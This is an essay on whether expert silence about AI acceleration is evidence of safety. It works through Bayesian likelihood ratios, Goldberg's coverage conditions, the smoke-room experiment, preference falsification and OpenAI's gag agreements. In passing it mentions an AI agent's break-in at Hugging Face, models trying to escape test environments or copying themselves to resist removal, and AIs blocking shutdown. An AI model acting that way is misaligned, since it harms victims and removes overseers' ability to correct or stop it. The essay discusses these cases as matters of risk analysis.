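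The strength of silence as evidence depends on a ratio: the chance that experts would keep quiet about a dangerous technology, divided by the chance that they would keep quiet about a safe one. People who argue from missing critics tend to consider only the first chance, which they think is very low. Suppose they are right and it is 4 per cent. If the experts seldom raise false alarms, the chance of silence about a safe technology might be 55 per cent. The ratio is then about 0.07, and the silence is strong evidence of safety. But if the experts object to most new things, the chance of silence about a safe technology might be only 8 per cent. The ratio is then about a half, and the silence is weak evidence, even though these experts are just as good at spotting real dangers. So even if premise 1 is true, an onlooker also needs to know how often serious people oppose things that turn out to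 be harmless.

A popular motto has it that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, used it in 2002 about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto is usually false. If bear tracks in the snow around a cabin would make it more probable that a bear had visited, then looking for tracks and finding none must make it less probable. His proof needs three assumptions:

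- the person is not already certain that a bear came;
- tracks are likelier if a bear came than if none did;
- the person takes account of everything else she knows.

Stephens describes a case that illustrates why the third assumption matters. A friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. The snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so smooth snow is no longer evidence about whether one did. A company that could stop its staff from talking about a danger would be in the friend's position. The makers of leaded petrol were partly in that position when they paid for most of the research into the fuel.

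For silence to count as evidence, somebody must also have looked for the danger. A person who never opens the cabin door sees no tracks, whether or not there are any. Stephens makes the same point about a drug whose side effects nobody has investigated. Similarly, a lack of warnings from chemists about superintelligence is little evidence that it is safe, since hardly any chemists have studied the question.

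Stephens notes that his proof gives only the direction of the change, not its size. So the silence of informed experts is usually some evidence, but the proof gives little support for basing a whole technology policy on that silence.

*Arguing from Ignorance*, a chapter on this type of reasoning, sets a stricter standard, requiring both an extensive search and a "closed world", which roughly means that the records searched contain every relevant fact. A railway timetable comes close, because if it lists no train at three in the morning, there isn't one. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an advanced AI could go wrong, so even a long search through the known ones cannot rule out the rest. It can still lower the probability of danger, which is the only conclusion drawn in the Bayesian version of the argument.

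People sometimes act on a lack of evidence for good reasons that have little to do with what is true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are sound even when nobody could expect the truth to have come to light. Criminal trials seem a natural example, since a court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove its case, whether or not it believes the accused is innocent. A government could likewise let developers go ahead until somebody proves a danger. That rule would settle who has to prove what, and nobody could infer from it that the danger was small.

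### If it were true, would she have heard?

In ordinary life people put premise 1 in the first person. The title of a chapter by the American philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, expresses the whole inference. In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but his news sources had barely mentioned it. By contrast, Goldberg writes, anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can be confident that it is still standing.

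The inference is relatively safe, he writes, when the facts are easy to observe, reporters are competent and able to publish, and their reports would reach the person relying on them. Philosophers call a community's ability to find and report facts of a given kind its coverage. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the labels of five conditions from Goldberg's more technical work. In plain words they come to this:

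1. **Source existence:** there are people whose business it is to find out.
2. **Reliable coverage:** they would discover the fact and report it.
3. **Sufficient interval:** they have had time to do so.
4. **Silence:** they have not reported it.
5. **Receptivity:** the person making the inference would have received the report.

Around 2007, few people studied AI risk, so it was doubtful that anyone was in a position to notice and report a danger. Everyone else's silence was therefore very weak evidence of safety. In 2026, researchers at universities, AI companies and outside evaluators work on the subject full time. If all of them said they had looked hard and found nothing to worry about, that should reassure an onlooker far more than the silence of 2007.

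Some kinds of fact are reported more reliably than others. An AI agent's break-in at another company is an event with a victim, and the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face within the month. But there is no superintelligence to inspect, so researchers cannot directly observe whether people could control one. If Amodei was right that the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, even a large and honest community of researchers would have had little to report that year, whether or not later models would be dangerous.

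In Pedersen and Kallestrup's ideal form of coverage, for a high proportion of claims of the relevant kind, a person has evidence for the claim through the source she relies on if and only if the claim is true. The "if" excludes missed dangers and the "only if" excludes false alarms, so the condition covers both halves of the likelihood ratio. Their example of a false alarm is an obituary of the elder George Bush that *Der Spiegel* published online in December 2012, almost six years before he died. They derive that, where the condition holds, lacking evidence good enough to justify believing a claim is itself good enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false.

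That is what a defender of the argument from missing critics would want. But the equivalence holds only where people have adequate evidence on one side or the other of nearly every question, which does not describe the debate about AI well. The 2023 survey found AI researchers split over whether the chance of something as bad as extinction was at least one in ten, which suggests that the field lacks adequate evidence either way. Pedersen and Kallestrup accept that nobody could realistically expect the equivalence to hold in some domains, possibly including arithmetic. Forecasts about machines that nobody has built seem a much clearer case.

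Silence is also weaker evidence when researchers have had little time to look for problems. A lack of bear tracks only covers some period, such as the past week. Researchers have had years to find problems in the models of 2023, but only weeks for a model that came out last month. In the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues warned of, dangerous systems might arrive faster than anyone could study them and publish. The lack of a warning about the newest system would then be weak evidence that it is safe.

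Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others have publicly objected to AI acceleration, so in 2026 nobody can correctly argue that it must be safe because they would have heard otherwise. The same reasoning is fairly good for some narrower claims. For example, if a model now on sale could copy itself across the internet and resist removal, somebody would probably have said so, since many people have both the means and the motive to check.

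Some onlookers still have the impression of silence, and the reason may be how receptive they are to reports of opposition. *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* (2024) uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, relevant sources are missing. In an echo chamber, dissent may get in, but members actively undermine it. A person whose reading never mentions the Statement on Superintelligence is in a bubble, and showing her the list of signatories might be enough to correct her impression. The list would do nothing for someone whose friends have taught her that everyone on it is a cultist or a paid advocate, because she already dismisses the reports she receives.

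People who treat silence as evidence can wrongly dismiss a warning when one finally reaches them. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats coverage, the assumption that "if that were true, I would have heard it by now", as a way of closing an argument with very little discussion, which people use to dismiss surprising claims. This saves a lot of time when a stranger announces that the Eiffel Tower has fallen down. But someone who answers every critic of AI with "if that were so, critics would have told me" can never learn of a danger from a critic. The reply is reasonable only if she has decided in advance whose warnings she would believe, and this critic is not one of those people.

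### Good objections and missing replies

A person who has heard the case against AI acceleration may still dismiss it because the experts have not changed their minds. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) defends a general version of this reasoning against Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that laypeople have no right to trust experts unless those experts publicly rebut even bad objections. Levy replies that public rebuttals would not help, because a layperson who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good rebuttal from a misleading one either.

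Levy thinks laypeople can rely on a cousin of Goldberg's inference: if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now. A person may say this if she is justified in believing that:

- experts would have addressed the objection if it were worth addressing;
- it would have changed expert opinion if it were good enough to do so;
- she would have heard about the change.

He limits this to the broad outlines of questions that matter to public policy. The media would report it if climate scientists stopped believing in man-made warming. They might not report a change in the estimate of climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98 degrees.

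AI risk is now prominent enough that a large change in expert opinion would reach the public. Levy infers that experts would respond to good objections because they are generally reliable, which is reasonable for a mature science with a long record. But nobody has such a record on superintelligence, and whether AI researchers judge its dangers reliably is part of the dispute. Some experts, including Hinton, did change their minds, and a layperson who trusts experts to respond to good arguments has to count that as evidence too.

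Levy also admits that his principle can't reassure the people who use it, because they may be unable to tell whether they are dismissing a bad objection to good science or a good objection to bad science.

His principle also applies to the mirror argument. It offers another explanation for a lack of good replies to the case for AI risk, which is that experts may not have thought the case worth answering. That was plausible when the case came mostly from a few outsiders on the internet, but it is much less so now that several of the most cited people in the field accept it. A real shortage of good replies in 2026 would therefore be better evidence of danger than the same shortage in 2007, but only if able sceptics had tried to write them, and most have other work to do.

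### Whose silence it is

Silence can also be evidence of danger. Young and colleagues begin with a man who doesn't deny having an affair. He wants his partner to believe he is faithful, and if he were, he could say so. His silence suggests that he can't say so without lying.

One study tested whether people reason this way. In it, 325 British participants read short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on his government's tax reforms. The question was either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth or whether they had worsened its debt. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member from another department, and he ignored the question either in parliament, where participants knew that lying was illegal, or on the street. Participants took silence about wealth as a sign that the reforms had failed, and silence about debt as a sign that they had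 worked. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the minister, since the junior member may not have known the answer, and when he was silent in parliament rather than on the street.

A mathematical model of the conflict between bias and honesty accounted for 98 per cent of the differences in average answers between the eight versions. The study tested how people interpret silence in an invented story, so it can't show that their conclusions are right. But their reasoning seems sensible, and it applies to AI too. If an AI company's spokesman refuses to say whether the firm's newest model tried to escape from its test environment, that is a bad sign, because he would want to say no if he honestly could. If a campaigner for a pause has seen the same test results and will not say that the model tried to escape, that is a good sign. Silence from someone unconnected to the issue,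 such as a poet, isn't evidence either way.

A count of silent people is nearly useless without some idea of what each of them knows and would like to say. The argument from missing critics is strongest when the silent people are informed and would gladly oppose AI acceleration if they could do so honestly, and weakest when they hope to make money from it.

The politician in the study had also heard a direct question. Most silence about AI comes from people whom nobody has asked. Even silence after a plain assertion is hard to interpret. Goldberg holds that an audience can normally expect people not to reject a statement silently. Klieber rejects this in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, a thesis on silence and its political uses. If a speaker tells a conference that AI will certainly be fine and nobody protests, then on Goldberg's view the speaker has some right to assume that nobody disagrees,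 unless there are special circumstances. Politeness and fear for one's job are such circumstances, and they occur at most conferences.

### From a danger to an audible objection

An onlooker hears an objection only if somebody notices a danger, thinks it worth opposing, speaks in public and reaches her. One can give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

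| Step | If the risk is high | If the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Comes to believe there is a grave danger | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Thinks it worth opposing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Speaks in public | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the onlooker | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In the right-hand column, the person who comes to believe in a grave danger is mistaken. The 0.02 at the bottom is the rate of false alarms.

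This potential critic is quite perceptive. She has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a real danger and is five times as likely to believe in a real danger as in an imaginary one. But most of her possible objections never reach the onlooker. The chance that the onlooker hears nothing from her is 90 per cent if the risk is high and 98 per cent if it is low. The likelihood ratio of her silence is therefore 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, which makes it hardly any evidence that the risk is low.

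Defenders of Premise 1 usually focus on the first step in the table, arguing that clever people would surely see such a large danger. They may be right, but a weakness in any later step would undermine the inference just as much.

Silence is even weaker evidence of safety if the danger itself makes people quieter. Suppose that companies with something to hide put more pressure on their staff, so that the chance of speaking in public falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the risk is high. The product of the left-hand column is then also 0.02, and silence is no evidence of safety, however perceptive the critics are. With any more pressure, silence would be evidence of danger.

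### Thirty possible critics

One person's silence may be weak evidence, but the argument from missing critics concerns the silence of a whole field. Suppose an onlooker starts with a 20 per cent probability that the risk is high and knows of 30 possible critics like the one in the table. How much their silence should change that probability depends heavily on whether they make up their minds independently.

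If they do, the chance that all 30 stay silent is 0.90^30, or about 4 per cent, when the risk is high, and 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent, when it is low. The likelihood ratio is about 0.08, so the 30 silences together are strong evidence, although each one is very weak evidence. The onlooker's odds of high risk fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 51, which is a probability of about 2 per cent.

At the other extreme, the 30 always make the same decision, perhaps because they all follow the same senior colleague or copy one another in an information cascade. The onlooker then learns from only one decision instead of 30, and the ratio is again 0.92.

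| | Probability of high risk after silence | Probability of high risk after any criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 30 separate decisions | about 2% | about 35% |
| One shared decision | about 19% | about 56% |

The same silence from the same number of equally able people lowers her estimate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent in one case, but only to 19 per cent in the other. Anyone who wants to use a field's silence as evidence needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and they can't learn that by counting the people who stayed silent.

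She may well not know whether the 30 people decide separately or as one. If she thinks the two cases equally likely beforehand, silence should move her estimate to about 13 per cent, which is nearer the weaker result than the stronger one. This is because silence should make her suspect that they are deciding as one. Thirty people deciding separately would produce at least one critic more often than not, while 30 deciding as one would stay silent 96 times in 100.

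False alarms can weaken the inference here too. If people still decide separately but each raises a false alarm with probability 0.08 instead of 0.02, silence lowers the probability only to about 11 per cent. Criticism barely raises it, to about 21 per cent, because a group like that nearly always contains a critic.

### What the end of silence must do

In each row of the table, silence lowers the probability that the risk is high, and criticism raises it. This holds for any numbers, as long as silence is evidence of safety at all. Whether the risk is high or low, the chance of silence and the chance of at least one objection must add up to 100 per cent. So if silence is more likely when the risk is low, an objection must be more likely when the risk is high. An onlooker who is reassured by silence should therefore be more worried when someone objects.

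The sizes of the two changes are also linked. Her possible new estimates, weighted by how probable each result was beforehand, must average out to the 20 per cent she started with. With one shared decision, she expected silence about 96 per cent of the time, so silence can lower her estimate only slightly, while the rare objection raises it a lot. With separate decisions, silence and criticism were both quite likely, and either can change her estimate considerably.

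The figure of 35 per cent applies to an onlooker who learns only that at least one of the 30 has objected. If she learns that exactly one has, and that the other 29 decided separately and kept quiet, her probability should be about 10 per cent. That is half of what she started with, though five times what it would have been after complete silence. With exactly two critics it is about 37 per cent, and with three about 76. A lone dissenter in a large and independent field can therefore be compatible with a fairly low risk, and people who dismiss him are not always being unreasonable, but they do have to take account of any others who object.

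Some people were reassured in 2015 because no eminent researcher was calling for a ban on superintelligence. By the same reasoning, they should have become more worried in October 2025, when Hinton and Bengio called for one. They might answer that the two men are unreliable judges, or that famous scientists often oppose harmless things. Either answer may be correct, but it also makes the earlier silence weaker evidence of safety.

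People who use the mirror argument have the same obligation. If a lack of good replies to the case for AI risk made them more afraid, a good reply should make them less afraid. They should also be able to describe roughly what a good reply would look like before they read Pinker or the founders of Mechanize.

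## Why people who have doubts say nothing

Most people in any field never speak publicly about its dangers, and their reasons differ. For example, three AI researchers might never have published anything about the risk of catastrophe. Anna has not looked into it. Boris read the case for alarm, thought it over and did not believe it. Clara read the same material and believed it, but she keeps quiet.

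Only Boris's silence is evidence of safety. Anna's silence is evidence only of how she spends her time. Clara's opinion is as much evidence of danger as it would be if she had published it, but onlookers can't use it because they don't know she holds it.

Suppose a field has 65 people, five of them public critics and 60 of them silent. If all 60 have examined the question and are not alarmed, then about 8 per cent of the people who have examined it are alarmed. The public record would be the same if 40 of the silent people had never examined the question, 15 had examined it and were not alarmed, and five were alarmed but said nothing. In that case, ten of the 25 people who had examined it would be alarmed, which is 40 per cent.

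Many people are probably in Anna's position. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Anyone who reads about AI risk will come across this idea within about an hour. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading about the danger makes people worry, or because people who find the danger silly don't read about it.

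### One list of bloggers

In June 2022 a contributor to LessWrong went through the blogs that Scott Alexander recommended on his site and sorted the writers by their view of AI risk. Most of the writers had encountered MIRI's arguments, and the contributor was puzzled that they wrote so little about them.

| Stated view of AI risk | Writers |
|---|---|
| Agrees, with original analysis | 2 |
| Agrees | 4 |
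| Ambivalent | 2 |
| Partly disagrees | 3 |
| Disagrees | 2 |
| None, to the compiler's surprise | 3 |
| None, but the blog covers other subjects | 5 |

These add up to 21, although the compiler wrote of 20 blogs.

Six writers agreed that the risk was serious and two flatly disagreed, so disagreement does not explain most of the silence. Of the six, only Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable foundation, wrote about the risk often, making it the main topic of 28 of his 88 posts. The others who mentioned it did so in one or two posts out of hundreds. A casual reader of all these blogs could easily have concluded after a year that hardly any of the writers were worried.

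The compiler guessed that the three surprising silences meant disagreement, reasoning that those writers would have said something if they had found the arguments true and important. That reasoning is premise 1 on a small scale, and the only evidence for the guess was the silence itself.

Some of the writers then explained themselves in the comments. One, who writes Applied Divinity Studies, thought AI risk was important but had nothing particularly smart to say about it. Every couple of years he felt bad about this, spent a few days trying to learn more, and concluded that he was no good at it. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, had more to add on other topics and disliked repeating what others had said. He said that even if an asteroid had an 80 per cent chance of hitting the Earth next year, he wouldn't do much about it, because other people would be more motivated and better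 placed. A reader quoted the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had left the subject to several smart people he knew, and complained that they had few "smart, tractable policy ideas".

None of these reasons depends on the danger being small. Ricón would apparently have said little even if he had put the danger at 80 per cent, so his silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an onlooker should learn almost nothing from it.

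The comments also showed that some of the stated views were weak evidence of what people believed. The compiler had put Applied Divinity Studies among those who agreed, because its author once wrote that AI made up about half of all existential risk. He explained that he had borrowed the figure from the philosopher Toby Ord as an input to a calculation and hadn't given it much thought. The compiler had counted Ricón as one of the two who disagreed, because of a line endorsing somebody else's argument. Ricón withdrew the endorsement within days and said that he no longer knew exactly what he had been endorsing. So one listed supporter and one listed opponent were closer to Anna than to Boris or Clara.

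ChatGPT came out that November and made the subject much harder to avoid, so several of the writers have since said more:

- Zvi Mowshowitz, who had agreed but seldom wrote about it, made AI his main subject from early 2023.
- Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in partial disagreement, went to OpenAI for a time to work on safety. In 2023 he wrote an essay on why he was nevertheless not terrified.
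- Dynomight, whom the compiler had placed among the partial dissenters on little more than a guess, argued in 2025 that the case for worry was simple. If thirty aliens with an IQ of 300 were on their way to Earth, people would reasonably be concerned.
- Rohit Krishnan, one of the three surprising silences, set out a sceptical case in 2023.
- Freddie deBoer, whose blog covered other subjects in 2022, has repeatedly attacked predictions of both an AI paradise and an AI apocalypse.

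Some of the writers who were quiet in 2022 were worried, and others were sceptical. The compiler was apparently right about Krishnan. The list favours people with strong views, because it is made up of writers whose later views are easy to find, and some of them may have formed their opinions only after 2022. Even so, anyone who had assumed that all the quiet writers were unworried, or that all of them were secretly afraid, would have made several mistakes in a list of 21.

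### The smoke-filled room

Clara may be keeping quiet because she wrongly thinks others don't share her doubts. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt something but each thinks the others don't. They hide their doubts to avoid looking foolish, and they mistake one another's calm for confidence.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the set-up. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some with two other people. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened and filled the room.

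Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the results in *Bystander Apathy*, an early post on the experiment:

- Of the participants who were alone, 75 per cent left to report the smoke.
- When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it in 38 per cent of the groups.
- When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent reported it.

The middle figure, 38 per cent, is worse than it looks because it is a share of groups, not of people. If each of the three people in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, somebody would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups. But there were only eight such groups, and somebody reported the smoke in three of them.

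People may also say nothing because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person hopes somebody else will speak up first and face the consequences. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, this doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about what the others think. Ricón's remark about the asteroid is a clear example, since he expected other people to be more worried than he was. Telling people that their colleagues share their doubts should help with pluralistic ignorance, but it could make diffusion of responsibility worse, because each person would have more colleagues to leave the task to.

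In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI. He argued that a fire alarm is usually weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that its real function is to let people leave without losing face, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought that no event would ever do this for human-level AI, so people who planned to start worrying once the danger was clear would keep looking calmly at one another until it was too late.

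Grace (2021), who later led the large survey of AI researchers, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious around others. But she doubts that they are paralysed until an alarm goes off, partly because real fire alarms don't reliably make people act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners were reportedly unwilling to leave before paying or finishing their meals, though she isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

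Grace thinks concern normally builds in small steps. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She thinks worry about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering in the 1970s spread in roughly this way, from a few people to many, with no single moment that settled the matter.

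If Yudkowsky is right, experts' calm is nearly worthless as evidence that AI acceleration is safe, and it will stay that way however much they learn. If Grace is right, their calm is misleading at first but becomes more informative over time, as people have more chances to speak. Events since 2021 look more like Grace's account. Opposition grew over several years and several open letters, as bolder people made it easier for others to speak. The Hugging Face attack did work a little like an alarm, since more than a thousand AI workers signed a letter soon after OpenAI disclosed it. But Yann LeCun took the same news as a sign of bad engineering.

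Grace also raises a more basic objection: the groups may not have been the ones in error. Three people who all doubt that some smoke is dangerous have more evidence that it is harmless than one person does, and people on their own may be too jumpy. The smoke in the experiment was harmless. She also points out that many things besides showing fear are hard to do in front of others. Most people would find it hard to wear a cape in public, or to walk out of a room where others are filling in questionnaires because hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling past the window. If the pressure is against doing anything unusual, it would also have silenced people with unusually high hopes for AI, at least while such hopes were unusual.

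The silent participants' later explanations are the most troubling result for anyone who wants to count Borises. Grace relates that they said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been afraid and hidden it. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, several thought it was artificial smog, and two suggested it was a truth gas to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all denied paying much attention to the other people in the room.

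So if surveyed, the silent participants would honestly have said that they noticed the smoke and concluded it was safe. By the three researchers' standard they were all like Boris, but many would presumably have reported the smoke if they had been alone. A sceptic's silence is good evidence of safety only to the extent that he made up his own mind, and he may not know whether he did.

Crowds may also be less passive than the experiment suggests. The podcast Skeptoid discusses a study of video footage from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in real fights and that somebody is more likely to help when more people are present. A fight is much harder to misread than smoke, and in 2022 the danger from AI was more like smoke. But the second finding supports Premise 1, because it suggests that a large field can produce some critics even if most of its members are shy.

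### Preference falsification

Clara may also know what her colleagues think and keep quiet because speaking up would hurt her in some way. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and in earlier work on revolutions.

Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference from the one she expresses in public. What she says depends on its effect on the outcome, the rewards and punishments she expects from other people, and the satisfaction of being honest. One voice among thousands seldom changes the outcome, so in practice she weighs honesty against punishment. The punishment usually gets lighter as more people speak up. Each person therefore has a threshold number of others who must speak up before she will.

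Ten researchers at one laboratory might all privately want AI development to slow down. The first would say so whatever the others did. The second and third would each speak once two people had spoken, the fourth once three had, the fifth once four had, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. Only the first would speak, because each of the others would be waiting for at least two people.

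Now suppose that the second researcher has a good year, feels a little safer in her job, and needs only one other person to speak first. She joins the first researcher. Two critics are enough for the third researcher to speak, three are enough for the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken. The number of public critics has gone from one to ten without anyone changing their opinion of AI.

Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. For AI, it means that the number of public critics can be a very poor guide to the number of private ones, and that public criticism can grow suddenly without any new discovery about the danger.

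He also describes a slower effect. When people hide what they want, they also hide the reasons and facts behind it, because mentioning those would reveal it. Newcomers who learn from people like Clara then never hear the case against the accepted view, so, like Anna, they have no doubts to hide.

The theory's obvious weakness is that it can explain any silence. A person convinced that AI researchers are secretly terrified can treat every calm statement from them as a falsified preference. The theory therefore needs an independent check, such as what people say anonymously, after they leave the job, or once their employer has changed its mind.

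The July 2026 letter offers a little of this, since people could sign it anonymously and two of the employers endorsed it. But the Hugging Face attack had just given everybody a new reason to worry, and a thousand signatures could come from people who had long been worried, people who had started that week, or both.

People's later accounts aren't fully reliable either. Kuran noticed that after a revolution, people who had been content with the old regime claimed to have opposed it all along. If worry about AI becomes respectable enough, some researchers who weren't worried in 2015 will probably say they were.

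### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

In 2022, Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, compiled explanations for why AI researchers said so little about human-level AI. He thought money was only a small part of it, since they could have said far more without coming close to losing their jobs. He thought the main reason was that the subject sounded weird. A researcher who raised it risked looking like an outsider, and colleagues might take her remarks as an attack on the field.

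Bensinger also thought that researchers wanted AI to sound powerful, so that their work would seem important, but wanted to sound sober themselves. It is hard to describe the long-term effects of very capable machines without sounding like science fiction, so in his account they avoided the subject. Some argued about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was the right term. Others said the big changes would come "someday", or that thinking about the future wasn't a scientist's job.

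A former researcher at a big technology company's AI laboratory replied that when somebody brought up the subject over lunch, colleagues found it distracting, because they had other work to do. They also found it rude, because it implied that the work they cared about was harmful, and low in status, because they associated it with people whose politics they disliked. Other commenters blamed the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much, for making the field wary of grand predictions.

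Some commenters disagreed that embarrassment was the problem. One, who sounds like Boris, didn't find the arguments very strong, and suspected that they were popular among people worried about AI because those were the people they had convinced. Another had tried to become Boris or Clara, but gave up after reading most of the introductions that Bensinger recommended and finding them old, long and full of gaps that were hard to assess.

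If embarrassment was hiding a lot of worry, researchers should have underestimated how worried their colleagues were. A survey conducted in the same months comes close to testing this. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then asked them to predict what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people, about 5 per cent of those who qualified by having published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

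Of the respondents, 58 per cent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 36 per cent thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of the others said the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and that they would have agreed to something milder.

The survey found little sign of pluralistic ignorance about AGI. Respondents correctly expected their colleagues to be split on whether AGI deserved priority, and Michael and colleagues concluded that the field knew the question was controversial. This counts against the simplest version of Bensinger's account, in which each worried researcher believes they are nearly alone.

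It doesn't count very heavily, though. When a field is split nearly down the middle, a person with no idea what her colleagues think will look well informed if she guesses 50 per cent. Respondents made much larger mistakes about questions on which the field leaned strongly one way:

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
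| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

All four predictions are closer to the middle than the real answers, as they would be if many people were unsure and guessed about half, a possibility Michael and colleagues mention. But this seems unlikely to fully explain the first row, where respondents expected almost three times the actual support. Scaling had prominent supporters, and many people may have mistaken the loudest view for the typical one. The most confident predictors had the largest average error.

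The first two rows have some bearing on AI acceleration, which in 2022 largely meant building bigger models. Nearly three-quarters of these researchers thought the field was already too focused on bigger models, and they underestimated how many colleagues agreed. Most of them presumably thought this was a poor use of talent and money, so it would be wrong to count them all as worried about extinction.

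In the survey, 41 per cent of respondents said governments should regulate the development and use of these systems. On average, respondents predicted that share about correctly, but 31 per cent guessed that at most a fifth of their colleagues would say so. A supporter of regulation who believed that would have had a good reason to keep her view to herself.

More than half of the respondents lived in the United States, and over a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, so the sample may not represent the field well. The survey also dates from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It would be worth repeating, ideally with a direct question about slowing down, since respondents were not asked to predict how many of their colleagues wanted that.

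Politicians may be hiding more worry than researchers are. Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear extinction should say so bluntly. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

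Soares's other evidence comes from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the people they asked who worked in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but as of June 2025 none would do so publicly.

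Preference falsification would produce that pattern, but so would politeness to an author. A politician at dinner with someone who expects the end of the world may exaggerate how much he agrees. Some of Soares's own acquaintances suspect that the officials were telling supporters what they wanted to hear, in which case their private statements were the false ones. Soares is candid about how he gathered his evidence, reporting that cold emails to very famous people mostly got no reply and that his attempt to keep a table of everyone he had asked "quickly devolved into chaos".

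Soares also recounts a disagreement with a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too mild to be believable, since people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. He admits that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed. But if he is right about how listeners react, cautious critics leave the strongest objection unspoken and make the danger look smaller to anyone who assumes they have said the worst they believe.

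### Contracts and whistleblower laws

Some people had signed a promise to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, one of the writers on the 2022 list who agreed that AI was dangerous, reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

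Keeping former OpenAI staff's promise not to criticize the company secret did more damage to the evidence than the promise itself. Onlookers who know about a gag can give people's silence less weight. Before May 2024, they had no way to know about this one, so the former staff seemed free to talk, and anyone who found their silence reassuring was giving it too much weight.

However, the agreements covered only people leaving OpenAI. A professor in Toronto or Berkeley had never signed one, so the agreements can explain why former OpenAI employees said little, but not why anyone else did.

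In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

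California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law forbids developers of the most advanced AI to use contracts or punishments to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill with similar aims in May 2025. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

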